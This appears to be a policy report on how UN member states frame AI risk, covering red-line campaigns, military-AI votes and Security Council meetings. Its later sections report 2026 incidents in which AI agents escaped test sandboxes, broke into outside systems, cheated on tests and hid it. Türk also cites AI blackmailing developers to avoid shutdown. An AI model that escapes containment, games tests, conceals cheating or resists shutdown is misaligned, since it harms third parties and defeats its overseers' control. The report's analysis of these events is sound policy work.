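Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, gave one reason for the silence in the same General Debate. She said many governments were not focusing on AI because the climate crisis was "taking out all of the oxygen". Climate change is a pressing concern for Barbados as an island. But three years later it co-hosted a summit on AI safety, so a government's priorities can change.

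Current harms also draw attention away from extinction. In the Council in 2025, Yemen's representative talked about the Houthi militias' use of AI for propaganda and for spreading autonomous weapons. Bangladesh's speaker discussed foreign disinformation in a very densely populated country. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that new inventions had repeatedly brought suffering to Africa, citing gunpowder and the naval technology that carried Africans into slavery. A government with that history will probably expect harm from a technology's owners before it expects harm from the technology itself.

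Mentioning extinction can also make a speaker look foolish, or hostile to Washington. In 2023 Albania's ambassador attributed warnings about the fate of civilisation to "more alarmist" people. In September 2025 the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that fixations on "so-called existential risk" were dangers to progress. A small state that uses the term now contradicts the country where most frontier labs are based, and from which it may want chips, investment or military help.

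UN officials have fewer reasons than governments to avoid the subject. They don't need allies to approve their speeches, and no foreign ministry will ask them to pay for what they propose. At the Security Council's first debate on AI, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated the warning from AI's own creators that it could pose existential risks.

Volker Türk, who heads the UN's human rights office, gave a similar warning in Geneva on 7 September 2026. Addressing the Human Rights Council, he said that humanity could face an existential risk from advanced AI, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on things the technology must never be allowed to do, and he wanted independent verification in place of companies' own reports.

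Türk described an AI that escapes its test environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, as "too powerful". He also complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI. But the Human Rights Council cannot bind states, so the countries that host the labs could ignore him without consequences.

Officials don't always use such language. In his September 2025 address to the Security Council, Guterres used none of the four terms and instead said that an algorithm must not decide "humanity's fate". Officials also have an interest in dramatic warnings, because the remedies they propose usually give the UN more to do. This doesn't make the warnings false, but it is a reason to check them against the science.

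### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners who want governments to act have had to decide whether to use the word "extinction" themselves. The most prominent recent case is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open appeal launched during the General Assembly's high-level meetings in September 2025. Its lead organisers were Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety.

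Red lines, in their definition, are specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Signatories urge governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They do not commit themselves to particular limits, which they leave to scientists and diplomats. The organisers offer examples of two kinds:

- Limits on how people use AI would bar them from handing decisions on nuclear launch to a machine, from using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and from deploying systems that pose as humans.
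- Limits on how AI itself behaves would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can attack critical infrastructure, and systems that copy themselves or that people cannot shut down at once.

The appeal does not mention extinction. Its signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that it will become increasingly difficult to exert "meaningful human control". They list engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations among the dangers.

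One of the organisers later explained that this was deliberate. After long hesitation, the team concluded that a message centred on extinction would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Early tests with signatories also suggested that policymakers found loss of control a more concrete idea. The organiser described loss of control as the precursor to most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, so an agreement to prevent it would cover them too.

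### Did the milder wording pay off?

It did bring in a wide range of people. The organisers count more than 300 prominent figures, over 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland. The list covers both the US and China, with OpenAI's chief scientist, several leading Chinese academics and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

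The organiser's claim is an informed judgement, but it can't be tested because nobody can repeat the exercise with stronger wording. Some signatories clearly had no objection to strong language, since three of the organisations have "existential" in their names. Stronger wording would have been a problem for politicians. Those in the organisers' tally are former leaders, who no longer have to answer to voters or allies. If even they would have balked at the word, presidents and ministers in office are likely to be more cautious. The milder text did not gain government support either, but its signing form is for individuals and organisations.

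The summit declarations partly contradict the organiser. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley declaration even though it used the word "catastrophic", so strong language does not always drive governments away. Countries have yet to sign a summit declaration that uses "extinction" or "existential".

The argument about concreteness is the better one. Inspectors could check whether a model has copied itself or resisted shutdown, whereas extinction happens once and leaves nobody to learn from it. Türk's two examples are similarly concrete. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was too, and it gave diplomats an actual event to discuss. Campaigners can name the worst outcome and still give concrete thresholds, as Türk did.

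"Human control" has its own drawback because many delegates already use the phrase for something else. In the Council in 2025, speakers from Pakistan, Panama and Portugal all asked for human control, meaning that a person must decide when a weapon kills. A delegate who hears about "losing meaningful human control" can think of drones and agree, without considering a frontier model that nobody can switch off. This ambiguity helps to collect signatures, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of what the signatory fears.

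Critics also complain that the milder wording hides the stakes. The *Global Call* lists the danger that could end human history alongside unemployment and disinformation. People can sign because of any item on the list, and governments can then satisfy them by acting on the easiest. The EU's own red lines, which became binding seven months before the *Global Call*, suggest that governments find it easiest to restrict how AI is used. The Next Web points out that the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act all concern how people apply AI to other people, for instance in social scoring, and none limits what a system may be able to do.

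States without labs may also be giving up one of their best arguments, that a few companies in rich countries are exposing everyone else to a risk of death without their consent. A poor country could raise this at the UN as a matter of justice, but none of the 31 speakers did so directly. Sierra Leone's minister came closest when he asked for global rules to limit the harm from a few countries and companies "wielding such immense power over the rest of the world". It is hard to say how much this would achieve. It would shame the labs' home governments, and a government that needs their help would hesitate to make the argument.

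The weakest objection is that mild words invite mild remedies. In the Council, Slovenia's president said "existential threat" and asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General and for AI risks to be put on the agenda. Panama's foreign minister used none of the four terms, but wanted an international regulatory framework, independent audits of AI systems and public scrutiny of companies that build large models. Mozambique did pair the word with a treaty, but only if credible evidence appeared. The *Global Call* is carefully worded, but it asks for enforcement and sets a deadline, which is more than any of the summit declarations did.

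A stronger reason to speak plainly about extinction is that such evidence may come too late, which is most likely if AI abilities improve very suddenly. If they improve more gradually, as most incidents so far suggest, warning signs should come first and the organisers' wording will be good enough.

Governments were not close to agreeing on red lines when Türk spoke, less than four months before the deadline. His omission of the word "extinction" probably had little to do with that. The American government already objected to international control of AI and would have refused a blunter appeal too.

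## What do these states ask for on military AI?

Governments that avoid the word "extinction" talk readily about weapons. On military AI, states without frontier labs have proposed prohibitions, set deadlines and put their texts to recorded votes, which they have seldom done on loss of control. They are conducting three debates at once:

- On autonomous weapons, they ask whether a treaty should ban or restrict them.
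- On wider military uses, such as sorting intelligence or recommending targets to a commander, they ask what counts as responsible use and who gets to define it.
- On nuclear command, they ask how far AI may enter the systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders.

The General Assembly takes up all three in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state. The committee votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again in December. The totals usually differ a little because some delegations attend one vote and miss the other.

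| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023, committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024, Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025, Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Wider military AI | 2024, committee | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
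| Wider military AI | 2025, Assembly | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear command | 2025, Assembly | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons and wider military AI hardly changed from year to year, but the United States voted for both in 2024 and against both in 2025, after its change of administration. The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In 2026 the resolution on autonomous weapons received 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

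### Autonomous weapons: a decade in Geneva

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has met there since 2017 without producing a binding agreement (Garcia 2026, in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*). The convention works by consensus, and Human Rights Watch (2024) blames a handful of major military powers for repeatedly using that rule to block treaty negotiations. In November 2023 the parties gave the experts up to twenty days of meetings over two years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the agreement would be a treaty.

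Some governments had already lost patience and begun to organise by region. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica, calling for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. The Caribbean Community adopted a declaration that September, and West African states followed in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. West Africa was not united, since Mali and Niger had voted against the Assembly's first resolution a few months earlier.

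Most supporters of a treaty want states to ban systems that nobody can use with proper human control or within the laws of war, and to regulate the rest, much as Malta proposed to the Security Council in 2023.

In 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), an international coalition of campaign groups. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and the Secretary-General wanted a treaty by 2026. Austria took the issue to the General Assembly that year, together with a group of 43 states, but the Assembly asked only for a report on states' views. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists India among the five states that opposed even that.

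The Assembly created a new forum in New York with its 2024 resolution, and Human Rights Watch welcomed the forum as a step towards a treaty. It met in May 2025. A Russian delegate later complained that a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions there.

The sponsors of the 2025 text show how much the regional work mattered. The United Nations voting record lists 30 member states and the State of Palestine as sponsors, and none of the 30 has a frontier lab. Twelve are from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two, Sierra Leone and Cabo Verde, are from West Africa. Austria, Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland also sponsored the text, but Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea did not.

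These sponsors cited fears of an arms race, a lower threshold for going to war and weapons reaching non-state groups, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Their main request was modest. In the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Assembly calls on the Geneva parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In committee, that paragraph received 135 votes, with five against and 13 abstentions. Only one other paragraph had as little support, and the rest received between 137 and 144 votes. The differences are small, but they suggest that a few governments would have preferred the resolution without the word "negotiations".

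### What Geneva decided on 21 November 2026

The Geneva experts finished a text defining autonomous weapons in early September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, whose country oversaw the talks, announced that 128 countries had agreed to it (Citizen Digital, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The convention's Review Conference in November then had to decide what to do with the text.

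Nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Most of them supported a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, while a smaller group wanted to finish in a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the smaller group, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

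Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the week:

- By Thursday evening its main parts stood in square brackets, the UN's sign for wording that delegations dispute. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon the screen showed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
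- During the night the supporters of a treaty accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two in the morning the text still had states negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions.
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

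Løvold's account of who objected to what deserves some caution, because he works for Lex International, an advocacy group, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said they would draft it over the next two years.

Bot Mutiny called this a collapse and The Brussels Times called it an agreement, and both descriptions are fair. The result falls well short of what nearly 100 states wanted, and the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty has passed. But it goes a step further than the 2023 mandate, because the parties will now draft an instrument rather than just its elements. The consensus rule has not changed, so Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028. The United States had proposed a five-year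 path to a non-binding agreement, which suggests it is in little hurry.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere. The obvious place is the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Garcia thinks that a treaty made there would be more inclusive but that the major military powers might not join it.

### Wider military uses: the Dutch and South Korean resolution

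Most military AI does not fire weapons. Armed forces use decision support systems, for example, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. Garcia worries about the speed of these systems. When one side decides faster, its rivals feel pressed to keep up, and both sides have less time for human judgement. The software can also behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training data, as most situations in a war are likely to be.

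The Netherlands and South Korea raised military AI in the General Assembly in 2024. According to the United Nations press summary, they asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. They also wanted states to share knowledge voluntarily with developing countries to narrow the gap in "responsible" military AI. This second request is another demand for access, but some states that usually support such demands dislike this one.

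Their 2025 text added three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The UN Secretariat estimated the cost at about $78,000 and said it would try to absorb it. The Dutch delegate told the committee that 63 states had already joined as sponsors. The delegate also promised to move gradually, saying, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint" (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025).

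The American delegate nevertheless saw this as the start of a global regime that would control "a critical technology" and America's soldiers. Russia objected that the sponsors promoted an exclusively Western approach and exaggerated the risks, since AI could make weapons more effective and reduce errors. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the American vote with President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

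Several states that voted yes also had complaints:

- Mexico abstained on some paragraphs because governments had never agreed what "responsible use" means. Its delegate said that technology should serve human development and not make "the military machinery more efficient", and regretted the sponsors' reluctance to mention human control clearly.
- Egypt, a member of the group that helped to prepare the text, also wanted stronger words on human control. It objected to treating the opportunities of military AI as equal to the risks.
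- India abstained on two paragraphs that referred to human rights law. In its view humanitarian law alone governs armed conflict.

Iran abstained on the text as a whole. Its delegate said that every state has a right to develop new technologies and that a few countries must not monopolise them. Mexico and Iran both distrust the word "responsible", but Mexico fears it will be used to excuse military AI, while Iran fears it will be used to keep military AI from others.

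The word comes from a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea also started. In The Hague in February 2023, some 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. About the same number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Separately, more than 50 states have endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI.

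Garcia credits middle powers and small states with opening a new way to make rules through these summits, but notes that signatories face no penalty for ignoring the principles. Russia's delegate dismissed the summits as "non inclusive", and Mexico made a related complaint about talks among small groups of like-minded countries. The number of signatures has fallen, while it rose at the civilian AI summits. Washington's change of position probably explains part of the fall in A Coruña, since governments that depend on American arms had one more reason not to sign.

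### AI in nuclear command

The Assembly first voted on AI in nuclear command in 2025. It "demanded" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Klare explains that supporters' fears include a hasty launch decision based on false or corrupted data. Garcia also lists false alarms in early warning, openings for hackers, and leaders being tempted to use their weapons sooner because they doubt the weapons would survive a first strike.

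Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan did not. France and the United Kingdom had sided with the middle powers on autonomous weapons and on military AI more broadly, but broke with them on this vote.

Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use, so they are unlikely to have objected to the principle. They probably did not want the Assembly making demands about their arsenals. There were 44 abstentions, compared with five on wider military AI. Many probably came from allies under American nuclear protection, for whom a yes vote would have meant contradicting all three governments.

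The 118 states made a firm demand that none of them can enforce. It still serves a purpose, because a nuclear power that let software make a launch decision would be defying a recorded majority, and three of the nuclear powers would also be breaking their word.

### Why are the demands firmer than on loss of control?

States that want rules on autonomous weapons start from humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A delegate can argue that a machine unable to do this is already unlawful, and ask other states to spell out the obligations they have accepted. Nobody can make the same argument about frontier models, because no treaty requires companies to keep their systems under control.

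These governments can also point to victims of military AI. Klare reported that Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another. Campaigners cite Israel's reported use of AI and autonomous weapons in Gaza, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. By contrast, the best-known loss-of-control incident, the breach of Hugging Face in 2026, harmed a company's systems and killed nobody.

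Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons have also given delegations specialists, draft definitions and a regular occasion to ask for more. Governments have had no comparable expert group in which to negotiate a text on loss of control. The talks explain why the demands on military AI are precise better than they explain any success, since a few states have been able to hold up a treaty there.

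Nuclear command is a hard case for all three explanations. AI in a launch system has no known victims, and governments have no dedicated forum for it. The danger is catastrophic and hypothetical, much like loss of control over AI, yet 118 states used the verb "demand". They may find nuclear war easier to imagine than a model that escapes its developers. They also give up nothing by making the demand, because almost none of them has nuclear weapons or wants a nuclear command system. In contrast, nearly all of them want access to advanced AI and worry that limits on it would apply to them too.

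This explanation also fits the way support shrinks as the request gets more demanding. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a text that looked forward to negotiations. Nearly 100 wanted binding negotiations in Geneva in November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. About a dozen supported a one-year deadline. These groups are not strictly comparable, because only 128 states belong to the Geneva convention, but the decline is what one would expect if many governments favour a treaty in general and hesitate over a particular one.

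### Middle powers that make or buy the weapons

If cost matters this much, middle powers with such weapons should prefer softer rules. They mostly do, though each in its own way.

Türkiye, whose companies sell armed drones to dozens of countries, fits this pattern best. It abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024 and 2025. In committee in 2025, it also abstained on each of the first six paragraphs put to a separate vote, so its objections went beyond a single phrase. A month later, it did not vote against or abstain on the Dutch and South Korean text, which places no limits on any weapon.

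Israel makes loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and this industry may explain its reluctance to support limits on autonomous weapons. It abstained on UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, then voted against all three texts in December 2025. The United States, its ally, changed its vote the same year, which may explain the timing.

India's position has shifted. It buys loitering munitions from Israel and voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but it abstained in 2024, and in December 2025 it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. By then the sponsors were sending the talks back to Geneva, where the consensus rule lets India block any outcome it opposes. India may have found that easier to accept than a text that moved the talks to New York.

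South Korea has developed armed sentry robots for its fortified border with North Korea. In committee it voted for paragraphs of the autonomous weapons text but did not sponsor the text, and it put its effort into the milder resolution on military AI. This looks deliberate, since the step-by-step approach means a government can be sincere about responsible use and still keep its options on weapons open.

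Fear of a neighbour, like having an arms industry, can make a state reluctant to support limits on autonomous weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in a UN vote on autonomous weapons in 2024, and Poland abstained again in 2025. War in their region gives these countries a reason to take military AI seriously, but also a reason to keep drones that might hold back a larger army.

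Belgium, Brazil and Switzerland sponsored the resolution despite having arms industries. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) attributes the reluctance in Geneva to countries that have the technology, naming the United States and Russia. Türkiye, Israel, India and South Korea are also parties to the convention, and any of them could block the instrument in 2028 under its consensus rule.

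## How did loss of control reach the Security Council by 2026?

In July 2023 the Security Council heard about loss of control mostly from invited experts, and nearly every government turned to other subjects. Three years later the Council held a meeting because of the issue. It held two other formal meetings on AI in between, and each time the member holding the presidency chose the subject.

| | 19 December 2024 | 24 September 2025 | 23 September 2026 |
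|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | United States | South Korea | France |
| Chair | Secretary of State Antony Blinken | President Lee Jae-myung | Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot |
| Theme | Artificial intelligence | AI and international peace and security | AI and international security, with a focus on frontier models |
| Briefers | António Guterres, Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun | António Guterres, Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue |
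| Format | Ministerial briefing | Open debate, with invited states | Ministerial briefing |

### 2024 and 2025: one warning among many

The United Nations listed the December 2024 meeting as the signature event of the American presidency of the Security Council. The briefers included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic of warnings about extinction. Mozambique, the only elected member to propose a remedy for existential risk in 2023, did not mention the risk this time.

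Greece, France and South Korea continued the discussion with an informal meeting on "safe, inclusive, and trustworthy AI" in April 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Two of the three later held formal meetings on the subject during their Council presidencies.

At the South Korean debate in September 2025, Bengio told the Council that AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years if trends continued, and that scientists did not know how to build systems that would always follow instructions. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he could imagine AI operating "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He asked governments to plan for this even if the probability was small, and to invest in ways to verify that other countries were keeping their promises, as they had done for nuclear weapons.

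The other two briefers had different priorities. Choi, a Stanford computer scientist who grew up in South Korea, thought developers relied too heavily on adding more data and computing power. She wanted smaller models that poorer countries could afford to build, and systems that work properly in languages other than English. Guterres's four priorities were human control over the use of force, regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and capacity-building.

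Most governments followed Choi and Guterres more closely than Bengio. The summary in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* roughly shows how they divided their attention.

African speakers focused on access to the technology and who owns it. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa had 18 percent of the world's population but 1 percent of its data storage and processing capacity, and refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Guyana's foreign minister also raised the digital divide. President Lee feared a "silicon curtain" between countries with the technology and those without it.

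European and Asian speakers said more about weapons. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, thought the Council should govern AI as it once dealt with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister argued that AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, leaving less room for diplomacy. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, an invited speaker, wanted the Council to lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict. He also called AI a "shield" against cyberattacks. A few months later, Poland abstained on the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. The Dutch prime minister asked the Council to consider AI's opportunities as well.

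Loss of control got much less attention. Lee and Slovenia's president came closest to discussing it, but neither asked for a remedy aimed at it. Denmark's representative stressed reducing risks and preventing misuse. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international framework for developing and using AI, but he cited transparency and equal access as his reasons.

Perhaps this is unsurprising, because Bengio was asking ministers to act on a forecast, and many of them had a war or an electricity shortage to talk about.

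### The incidents of 2026

By the next summer there were real cases to discuss. From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to cut them off from the internet. The agents got around the protections and searched for the answers to the exercise they had been set, as Barrot explained in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026).

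*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's own reconstruction counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They attacked another company in pursuit of a fairly ordinary goal, cheating on a test.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during similar tests. Barrot wrote that Claude models had entered one company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

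On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

These cases fell far short of the irreversible loss of control that Bengio had described. People stopped the agents, and the known damage was limited. A sceptic can fairly blame much of it on careless testing. But the incidents undermined the assumption that a country without a frontier lab would have time to watch the danger develop elsewhere. Australia had no part in OpenAI's tests and could not supervise them, yet an OpenAI agent still got into one of its government's systems.

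There may also be cases that no government has heard about. Barrot wrote that he could list only the incidents France had been alerted to, and that it would be naive to think these were all of them.

### What the Council heard on 23 September 2026

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 to call the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France justified bringing these risks to a body responsible for peace and security by arguing that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Loss of control fits the Council's mandate less obviously than this kind of misuse, because no state or armed group needs to be behind it. But an AI agent that breaks into another country's systems could easily start a dispute between governments.

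Anthropic had sent a co-founder to brief the Council in 2023. This time the chief executives of both OpenAI and Anthropic spoke, Altman in the chamber and Amodei by video. They described AI in terms that most diplomats had avoided. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

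Bengio, now speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, described events where he had earlier made forecasts. He told the Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He said, "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human." He acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He named three threats that no country could contain alone: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

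The briefers agreed on one practical request. All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way of reporting it.
- Altman wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could learn of new threats.
- Amodei proposed that countries notify each other of incidents that matter for global security.
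- Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to have to publish full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did.

Of the proposals made that day, this one would help a country in Australia's position most, and a government needs no computing power to receive a warning. The proposals don't specify who would require companies to report, or whether a company would have to tell the victim's government directly or only its own government.

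The briefers differed much more on how to prevent incidents. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and safely run them. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that he also said labs in San Francisco could not take the most important decisions alone. Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He would add common standards for testing models and a system that lets states assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI.

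Bengio also rejected the companies' usual defence that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said. This is a strong reply to the companies' claim that they are trapped, but a weaker one to the worry about rivals. One company can slow down without slowing the others, which is why the executives were asking governments for common standards. Even so, a state without a lab can ask OpenAI to show the evidence that Altman said a company should have before it builds.

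Delangue's company had been the victim, yet he was the least comfortable with frightening language. He warned against "fear-based" accounts, science-fiction imagery and talk that treats AI as a person. Xinhua reported that he saw the biggest risk in an "asymmetry of powerful AI", which could let attackers outmatch defenders and leave most companies and countries far behind a handful of others. His remedy was more open-source AI. He had an interest in this answer because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, just as Altman and Amodei have an interest in standards that their companies can meet. But his briefing was the closest to what Algeria and Somalia had said a year before.

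Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said AI's abilities should develop only as fast as people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged states to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

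The United States rejected this approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that worries about control were no reason to pause development. He offered allies and partners a share in the benefits instead. Washington had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models earlier in the year, which gave other governments reason to question how dependable that offer was. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for shared governance and equal weight for development and security. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and wanted any dialogue to be limited to governments and run by consensus.

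The ten elected members were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. None has a frontier lab, and neither Xinhua nor Borenstein and Peltz quoted any of them, though the press reported the views of three company heads at length. This is a small example of the imbalance Delangue complained about.

### Did the incidents change anyone's position?

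Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia were elected members of the Council in both years, so their statements would be the best test of whether the incidents changed minds generally. In 2025 Somalia spoke about colonialism, Greece and Pakistan mainly about military AI, Denmark about misuse, and Panama about a regulatory framework. If the incidents did change minds generally, these governments should have put more weight on loss of control in 2026. The press coverage does not mention these five, so the comparison has to rest on the permanent members.

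| State | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI as a great technological revolution that should serve peace | Development no faster than people's ability to control it; common rules through the UN |
| United Kingdom | "Resilience" as the only way forward | A single set of global standards |
| United States | Rejected centralised control and global governance | Rejected new global governance and any pause |
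| China | International consensus on AI governance | Shared governance, with development and security given equal weight |
| Russia | Warned of an AI race but thought the Council poorly suited to the subject | National controls; consensus between governments |

France's position changed the most. In February 2025 it hosted the Paris summit, whose declaration left out severe risk. At the Council that September it praised AI as "the major technological revolution of our century", and according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda*, both France and Britain emphasised AI's potential for peacekeeping. A year later France chaired a meeting on loss of control.

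Barrot wrote that France called the meeting because particularly serious accidents had happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to secure their models better. This is direct evidence that the incidents led to the meeting, though it comes from a minister justifying his own initiative. Another motive was that France wants to lead on AI rules, a subject on which it has been building coalitions for years. It could choose the theme because it held the Council's presidency that month.

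Britain's position changed less. Its government had worried about frontier models since the Bletchley summit in 2023, and in 2025 its speaker told the Council to expect a flood of "super-powerful AI". In 2026 Britain proposed a more ambitious remedy. A different minister spoke each time, and Miliband pointed to the executives' testimony more than to the breaches.

The three other permanent members largely kept their positions. The American case is the most telling, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company, and Kratsios still saw no reason to accept international rules. The incidents may have had some effect outside the chamber. Days before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary said that Washington and Beijing had discussed a way of notifying each other about AI incidents that could affect national security, though a bilateral channel would not have warned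 Australia.

The evidence suggests that the incidents strengthened governments that were already willing to regulate and did little to persuade those that objected in principle. This evidence is weak because it covers only five states, none of them typical of the UN's membership.

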